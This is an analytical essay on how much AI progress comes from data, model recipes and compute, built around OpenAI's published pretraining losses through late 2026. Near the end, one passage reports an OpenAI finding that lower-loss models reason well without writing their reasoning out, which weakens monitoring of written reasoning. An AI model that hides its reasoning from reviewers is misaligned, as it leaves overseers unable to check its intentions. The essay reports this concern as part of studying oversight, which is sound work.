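Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments don't measure improvements in data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The oldest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, and the newest is UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program that learned which text improves a model.

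Patel and Han compared the models by their average scores on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests instead of by their losses, because the models trained on different text. They repeated runs with different random seeds to reduce noise. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better model recipes. Adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two kinds of improvement were largely independent, and a better recipe did not need a particular dataset to be useful.

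If the gains multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold, and data accounts for roughly two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. This is consistent with Gundlach's result, because the transformer was already standard by 2019. Both studies find that changes to the transformer since then have saved only a modest amount of compute at small scale.

### What a small test can miss

The largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment used about one two-millionth of the compute that Forethought estimates for GPT-4. A recipe with a slightly better exponent could look ordinary at that scale but be very valuable in a frontier run.

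A small test can also miss the value of innovations that large runs need to work at all. As models and computer clusters grow, the signals used to update the parameters can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become impossibly slow. Patel and Han argue that model research contributed mainly by removing such obstacles, and only secondarily by saving compute. If an old recipe breaks down before it reaches the new recipe's performance, no amount of compute will let it match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. The same innovation may show almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where both recipes train without trouble.

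The value of data may change with scale too. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from seeing only the best text. A large model can learn from more text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the model has to train on it dozens of times. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. If so, part of the twelvefold gain would disappear in a large training run.

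On the other hand, a small test captures little of the benefit of a larger dataset. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which even the 2019 collection could supply. A run with GPT-3's compute needs about a trillion, more than a hundred times what that collection holds, so the size of the newer datasets would be an advantage there.

Evidence from somewhat larger runs is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of training datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, but the team that made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset.

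Small tests can also overstate how well a method works at scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers from the University of Chicago report that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. More compute may therefore lead to better methods, as well as the reverse.

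### Why the yearly estimates differ

Researchers have estimated yearly efficiency gains by studying released models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 results on two standard text collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank, and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold gain per year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a sixfold gain per year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a 16- to 60-fold gain per year.

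The yearly figure for Patel and Han in the table is calculated from their six-year totals.

| Study | Years covered | Yearly gain | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.9 | Average test score in new small runs |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Loss, extrapolated from small runs |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | about 3 | Published results on two text collections |
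| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly recent models | about 6 (range 1 to 50) | Index built from 38 benchmarks |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | Least compute used to reach an index score |

The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues relates a model's capability score S to its training compute C:

S = k × ln C + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and assumes that models within a family differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's rise in b, an unchanged recipe would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, times as much compute.

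The result depends heavily on k. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so more of the observed progress must have come from better recipes. The Llama 2 family alone, where k was 0.20, gives a yearly gain of 4. Llama 3.1 alone, where k was 0.12, gives about 20, and the team does not know why that family differs. The method also assumes that k is the same for every recipe, which means each innovation saves the same factor of compute at every scale, but Gundlach's results contradict this.

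The same figures suggest that roughly half of recent progress, or slightly more, came from better algorithms and data. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year. If better algorithms and data account for 0.30 of that, the central estimate, about 0.25 is left for compute. At k = 0.168, this means compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of fourfold growth. The split is uncertain because the estimated contribution of better algorithms and data ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that compute had contributed more over the longer period.

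MIRI's figure is much higher partly because it measures how quickly developers can catch up. MIRI took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and tracked how the least training compute any model had used to reach each score fell over time. It fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave a factor of 57. In one comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute.

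Matching an existing model's abilities is easier than reaching them first, because a developer can use distillation, and compute estimates normally leave out the larger model that serves as the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Such a saving does not show how the first laboratory to reach a level of ability could do so with less compute. MIRI also tested reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the saving in training compute came from using more inference compute.

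Its data are also noisy. The yearly gains it reports range from 2 to about 30,000 across index scores. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 benchmark study, argued in the comments that such a wide spread makes the method unreliable. He added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. He first attributed the high result to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but withdrew that explanation when a new analysis without them still gave 16 and 44. He also agreed that a threefold gain is too low for catching up.

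Another problem for statistical studies is that the developers with the most compute may also have the best recipes. A study that assumes all laboratories have equally good recipes at any given time would then credit some of the benefit to the wrong cause. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argues that correcting this could lower the 2024 estimate of the rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine, or raise it.

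Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year once post-training is included, with a range of 2 to 50 times. It acknowledges that this is hard to explain with new algorithms alone. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer recipe about a million times as efficient, although the two architectures are not that different. Better data could explain part of the gain, and so could innovations that become more valuable with scale. Epoch AI thinks data is the better explanation for the latest progress, because abilities have improved without much growth in training compute.

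### Hooker's argument

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker, a former head of Cohere Labs, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. She had asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her later essay points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hooker also finds a systematic trend of small models outperforming larger ones in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

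These examples are good evidence that size alone does not determine performance, and that a large model can soon become outdated. But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Llama 3 8B took more than twice as much as GPT-3 because Meta trained it on so much text. The small models also used newer training recipes than the large ones. The examples would show that scale had stopped helping only if the small models matched much larger ones trained with the same recipe and similarly good data.

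Developers can use better recipes for large models too. Within each Llama family, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose with compute. Even in Llama 3.1, the family with the lowest slope, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.28 to the score, half the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The two older families had higher slopes, which might suggest that returns to scale are shrinking, but with four models per family this is weak evidence.

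Hooker's examples better support the returns claim. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a competitor can match a training run with a tenth of the compute after about two years. If it falls sixteenfold a year, as in MIRI's median for catching up, this takes about ten months. The larger model's developer has to earn back the extra cost in that time, even if the scaling law holds perfectly.

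### Condition or addition

The LSTM results suggest that loss would have kept falling without the transformer, but that training would have been too expensive for most of the later growth in scale. By Gundlach's extrapolation, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and a good split between parameters and text. The LSTM would need nearly as much compute as Forethought estimates for GPT-4, while the transformer would use less than a twentieth of GPT-3's.

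Language models did not need a new innovation for each tenfold increase in scale. Gundlach and colleagues studied a decade in which compute for these models grew by about seven orders of magnitude, and they found only two innovations whose value clearly grew with scale. The scaling exponent hardly changed between the retro and modern transformers. Most of the other measured improvements reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss but did not determine whether the next tenfold increase would work.

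There is a stronger case that scaling requires the innovations that keep large runs stable, because a run can fail without them. Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of these innovations, and Patel and Han's runs, which include the 2019 recipe, are too small to show which of them are unnecessary for a frontier model.

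## OpenAI's published loss figures, 2022 to 2026

Most public evidence on pretraining comes from small experiments, open models or single forecasts that a company chose to disclose. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, adds a longer record of frontier models by giving the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Laboratories usually keep these numbers secret, and Pachocki acknowledges that they give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

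The test text is computer code. Hindustan Times describes it as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. OpenAI had also used internal code as the test text for its 2023 forecast of GPT-4's loss. Pachocki says he chose this measure because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining.

### The values

Pachocki's text gives only three approximate losses. The more precise values in the table are readings of his chart in *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The last column is e raised to the reading, on the usual assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

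| Date | Model | Loss in Pachocki's text | Loss read from the chart | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 0.986 | 2.68 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 0.913 | 2.49 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.909 | 2.48 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | – | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | – | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | – | 0.902 | 2.46 |
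| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | – | 0.893 | 2.44 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | – | 0.888 | 2.43 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | – | 0.871 | 2.39 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 0.848 | 2.33 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.828 | 2.29 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 0.783 | 2.19 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.76 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | – | 0.732 | 2.08 |

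Pachocki gives a figure of 0.76 for the model that began resolving open mathematics problems, but doesn't name it. GPT-6.2 Astra is the only point on the chart that fits. Two models in the same row share a point on the chart, presumably because OpenAI built both on the same base model.

The loss fell by 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over the next 33 months, to GPT-5.2, it fell by only 0.025. GPT-4.5 was the only model in that period with a much lower loss than the others, and OpenAI released nothing with a lower loss for a year afterwards. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.127 in eleven months.

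### What a step in loss means

Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell from 0.913 to 0.761 and perplexity from about 2.49 to 2.14. The typical probability that the model gives to the next token (the geometric mean) rose from 40% to 47%. This gain compounds over a passage, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A typical 100-token passage becomes e^(100 × 0.152), or about four million, times more probable. Its probability is still only roughly one in 10³³, because the code could have continued in so many other ways.

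Pachocki prefers to describe pretraining as building a compressor. A model that predicts text well can compress it by giving short codes to the tokens it expects. A token to which it assigns probability p needs about −log₂ p bits. A million tokens would take up about 165 kilobytes at GPT-4's loss and 137 kilobytes, or 17% less, at GPT-6.2 Astra's.

The average loss also doesn't show which tokens improved. Much of any program is nearly certain given what came before, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names. Suppose four-fifths of the tokens have a loss of 0.1 each and the remaining fifth have a loss of 4.165, which gives GPT-4's average of 0.913. If all the improvement comes on the hard fifth, their loss has to drop to 3.405 to bring the average to 0.761. The probability the model gives the right token then rises from 1.6% to 3.3%. In this invented example, a small drop in the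 average comes from a doubling of the probability on the hard tokens. The same drop could also come from better guesses about OpenAI's formatting habits, which would be worth much less.

### Loss beside the capabilities index

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose throughout the period when the loss was nearly flat.

| Model | Date | Loss (chart reading) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
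|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | 125.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.893 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.888 | 153.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.783 | 167 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the index rose by 28 points while the loss fell by 0.025. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by another 13.2 points while the loss fell by 0.105, about four times as much. The second period was also shorter, so the loss fell about 15 times as fast, but the index rose only about 1.7 times as fast, at roughly 18 points a year instead of 10.

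The loss column measures the base model, while the index column measures the finished product, including its reasoning training and whatever inference compute the testers allowed. Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. That seems right judging by this loss alone, but better pretraining data could have improved other abilities without improving predictions of OpenAI's code.

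It's less clear why the index didn't speed up more in 2026. Gains from reasoning training may have slowed just as pretraining picked up, which would fit Ord's forecast for reinforcement learning. Or the index may not measure what the newest models do best, because few benchmarks contain open research problems. The comparison also has only four rows, so a small change in one score can change the result. If GPT-6 Astra's score were two points lower, the rate for 2026 would drop by almost three points a year.

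Flat loss before 2026 is also poor evidence that pretraining had stopped working. Most leading models of those years used less than three times GPT-4's compute, so OpenAI was probably not making the large increases in compute that would test the scaling law. A company can use an efficiency improvement to lower loss or to make a smaller, cheaper model with the same loss, and the chatbot market rewarded the second. The chart doesn't show whether loss stayed flat because of that choice or because of a shortage of new ideas.

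### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki argues that laboratories create new abilities mainly by lowering the loss, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out what the base model can already do. By his account, GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 made productive use of written reasoning, which encouraged OpenAI to train reasoning models. Models with a loss below 0.8 showed what he calls transformative abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics.

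He admits that nobody could tell in advance which ability would appear at which loss. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, says that not one person on Earth had predicted the losses at which they would appear. The sequence is therefore a description after the fact, and an imprecise one. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's chart marks GPT-5.6 Sol as a cybersecurity expert at a loss of 0.828, while the text puts the big change in that field below 0.8. Both can be true if they refer to different levels of skill, but then the thresholds depend on the level chosen.

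The most striking example is in mathematics, where OpenAI credits GPT-6.2 Astra on its chart with solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and Pachocki says groundbreaking results began once it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76.

日本時事新聞 urges some caution about that label. The chart doesn't name the problem. In September, OpenAI had announced that an internal model well ahead of GPT-6 Astra had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a smooth external force. The Clay institute considers a solution only after two years in print and broad acceptance by mathematicians, so the claim is still OpenAI's own. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem, so if the label refers to this result,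 a great deal of inference compute contributed as well as a low loss.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't say what they will be and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. The internal model's loss is 0.032 above that range, a smaller gap than the 0.045 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which came out two months apart. His forecast is hard to test because almost any impressive new ability in that range would seem to confirm it.

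He also proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and stay within them until they meet a stated milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to PYMNTS, he did not specify a first limit or a date.

### Research, compute and automation

OpenAI attributes the steep drop in loss in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation. Pachocki adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

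According to a separate OpenAI report of 18 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, people came up with every idea that the pretraining staff named as important for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some staff said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and some researchers credited Codex with an important insight.

So the recipe changed as the loss fell, and OpenAI's own researchers thought the changes mattered. Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, wrote a half-joking summary of Pachocki's essay, and Zvi reproduces the summary. Barak writes that clever ideas lower the loss and that models with a lower loss are better at having clever ideas, and he doesn't mention larger computers.

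None of this establishes the recipe claim. An idea can be important because the old recipe would have failed at the new scale, or because it lets a model reach the same loss with less compute. OpenAI has not published how much of the fall in loss came from ideas and how much from compute, and the split can't be worked out from the chart.

### The missing compute axis

Raschka takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued, but would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP. OpenAI has plotted it only against time, which is the most serious gap for anyone interested in scaling laws.

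Any estimate of compute from the loss depends almost entirely on the irreducible loss, which Pachocki says nobody knows. The table uses the exponent of 0.154 from DeepMind's 2022 formula. The middle column gives the increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the recipe) that would explain the fall in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The last column gives the loss that the same curve predicts for ten times GPT-4's compute.

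| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed, GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra | Predicted loss at ten times GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 0.640 |
| 0.3 | 4.9 times | 0.730 |
| 0.5 | 13 times | 0.790 |
| 0.6 | 44 times | 0.820 |
| 0.7 | about 1,500 times | 0.849 |

A range from 2.7 to 1,500 is too wide to be a useful estimate. DeepMind also fitted the exponent to web text, and code may follow a different one.

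The last column bears on GPT-4.5, which probably used about ten times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI published no loss for it at launch, but its actual loss was 0.876, higher than every prediction in the column. At face value, this is a surprising shortfall, because GPT-4.5 also had the benefit of two more years of improved methods. Assuming an even higher floor can't close the gap, since the floor must lie below the 0.732 that OpenAI has since reached.

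Several explanations for this are consistent with the scaling law. The exponent may be wrong for code. OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 as a chat model and may have trained it on a smaller share of code than its later models. The tenfold figure comes from remarks by OpenAI staff and may be inaccurate. The two losses may also be in different units, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between the two models. OpenAI's own forecast of GPT-4.5's loss on this codebase, like the one it published for GPT-4, would settle the matter.

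OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra. A customer in November 2026 therefore paid far less than at GPT-4.5's launch for a base model with a much lower loss. This weakens the returns claim as it looked after GPT-4.5, although prices also reflect competition and better chips, and they leave out the cost of training.

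### Tokenizers and the test text

Zvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. o200k has roughly twice the vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model is equally good.

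If o200k needs 4% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss of 0.913 would correspond to 0.913/0.96, or 0.951, in the newer units. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would then grow from 0.009 to 0.047, and the change of units would explain much of the flat stretch. With a floor of 0.7, a 4% difference would also put GPT-4.5 on the curve in the table above. The true difference for this code is not public, so the tokenizer could entirely explain GPT-4.5's apparent failure. The fall within 2026 is more reliable, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

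Toby Ord worries more broadly that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Zvi, who reports this, doubts it but thinks it possible. Zvi also notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small.

A small test set makes every loss less certain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the 2026 fall. All the models were tested on the same data, so an unusually easy or hard file would shift all their losses in a similar way. Seven chart readings in a row, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, are each lower than the one before. Noise could more easily explain the changes of about 0.005 during the flat stretch.

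A bias that grows over time would be a bigger problem. OpenAI's code is a narrow kind of text, and a laboratory that wants better programming assistants has good reason to train on more code. Its loss on code would then fall faster than its loss on text in general. The 2026 drop in loss began with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, and Raschka names the share of code in the training mix as one source of the gains he expects. Newer models were also trained on newer text, so they may know more of the libraries that the snapshot uses. There is no direct evidence that either effect was large.

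Pachocki warns that loss on code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on, and suggests comparing them with modern models on general text. Comparing models on general text would also help with the models of 2026. Lourie and colleagues measured one set of models on web pages and then on code, and found that the choice of test text can reverse which training data looks better.

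### Correlation with abilities

Zvi accepts that loss and ability have moved together, but asks how much of the correlation exists only because everything in AI improves over time. Any two quantities that rise or fall steadily for four years will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. He doesn't doubt Pachocki's account of the mathematical results, but says it doesn't show that the lower loss caused them.

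GPT-4.5 is the clearest exception to the trend over time. It came out before o3 and had a lower loss (0.876 against 0.902), yet it scored about 10% on the first ARC test, while o3 scored about 60%. Reasoning training easily outweighed the difference in loss. GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o, which had a loss of 0.904 and no reasoning training either, on all six benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both. So loss seems to matter when the later training is similar, although the two models differed in other ways too.

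Zvi also describes GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 as having similar losses. Their chart readings differ by 0.028, slightly more than those of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4, with a loss of 0.871, is a closer match to GPT-4.5.

Another OpenAI report, dated 10 November, gives some support to Pachocki's view. It found that models with a lower loss were better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, according to 日本時事新聞. Without written reasoning, the result depends more on the base model. The finding also worries OpenAI, because its staff read the written reasoning to check for bad intentions, and a model that can do without it is harder to monitor.

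Google DeepMind researchers also objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, PYMNTS reports. This is certainly true of facts, since the larger GPT-3 models did worse on TruthfulQA. Pachocki doesn't claim otherwise. The drawbacks he lists include that loss is far removed from any useful task and that written reasoning makes models far more capable without changing their loss.

First reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra were mixed. Willison (2026) wrote that it scored slightly below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks, and that some users found its communication style confusing. The lower scores would count against loss as a guide to performance only if Claude's base model had a higher loss, and Anthropic has not published that figure.

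### Microsoft's 0.819

Microsoft soon became the second laboratory to report a loss on the same text. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, gave a figure of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base in a statement that Zvi quotes. OpenAI had allowed Microsoft to use its evaluation set, and the two companies use the same tokenizer, so Suleyman calls the numbers directly comparable. He puts the model in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose loss is 0.828 as read from the chart.

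To compare models with different tokenizers, he suggests bits per byte, which is the total loss, converted to bits, divided by the length of the original text in bytes. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a million bytes of code into 250,000 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.819 per token. That comes to 0.295 bits per byte. If another company's tokenizer produces 300,000 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.70, the second model looks better per token but is slightly worse, at 0.303 bits per byte. This measure accounts for differences in tokenizers, but laboratories would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

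MAI-2 Base appears to be the model that Microsoft announced in October as MAI-Base-2. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that it is a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active at a time, and that Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors for 38 days. The processor count and training time allow a rough estimate of its compute, which the OpenAI chart does not. If each processor sustained between 0.5 and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run used between about 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with perhaps 2 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5.

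On these figures, Microsoft reached a loss 0.057 below GPT-4.5's with less than half the compute. Scale can't explain that, so the difference must come from a better recipe, including the choice of data. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, Microsoft says its pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient, measured in FLOP, as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have checked this claim.

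The result also makes it less likely that the fall in OpenAI's loss is a quirk of its training data, since another company's model did well on the same code. But Microsoft is not fully independent of OpenAI. Exame notes that Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and its engineers may have borrowed methods or data. A figure from a laboratory with no such ties would be a stronger check. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but Zvi points out that it recently went public and is in a quiet period until 14 December, during which securities law makes new disclosures risky.
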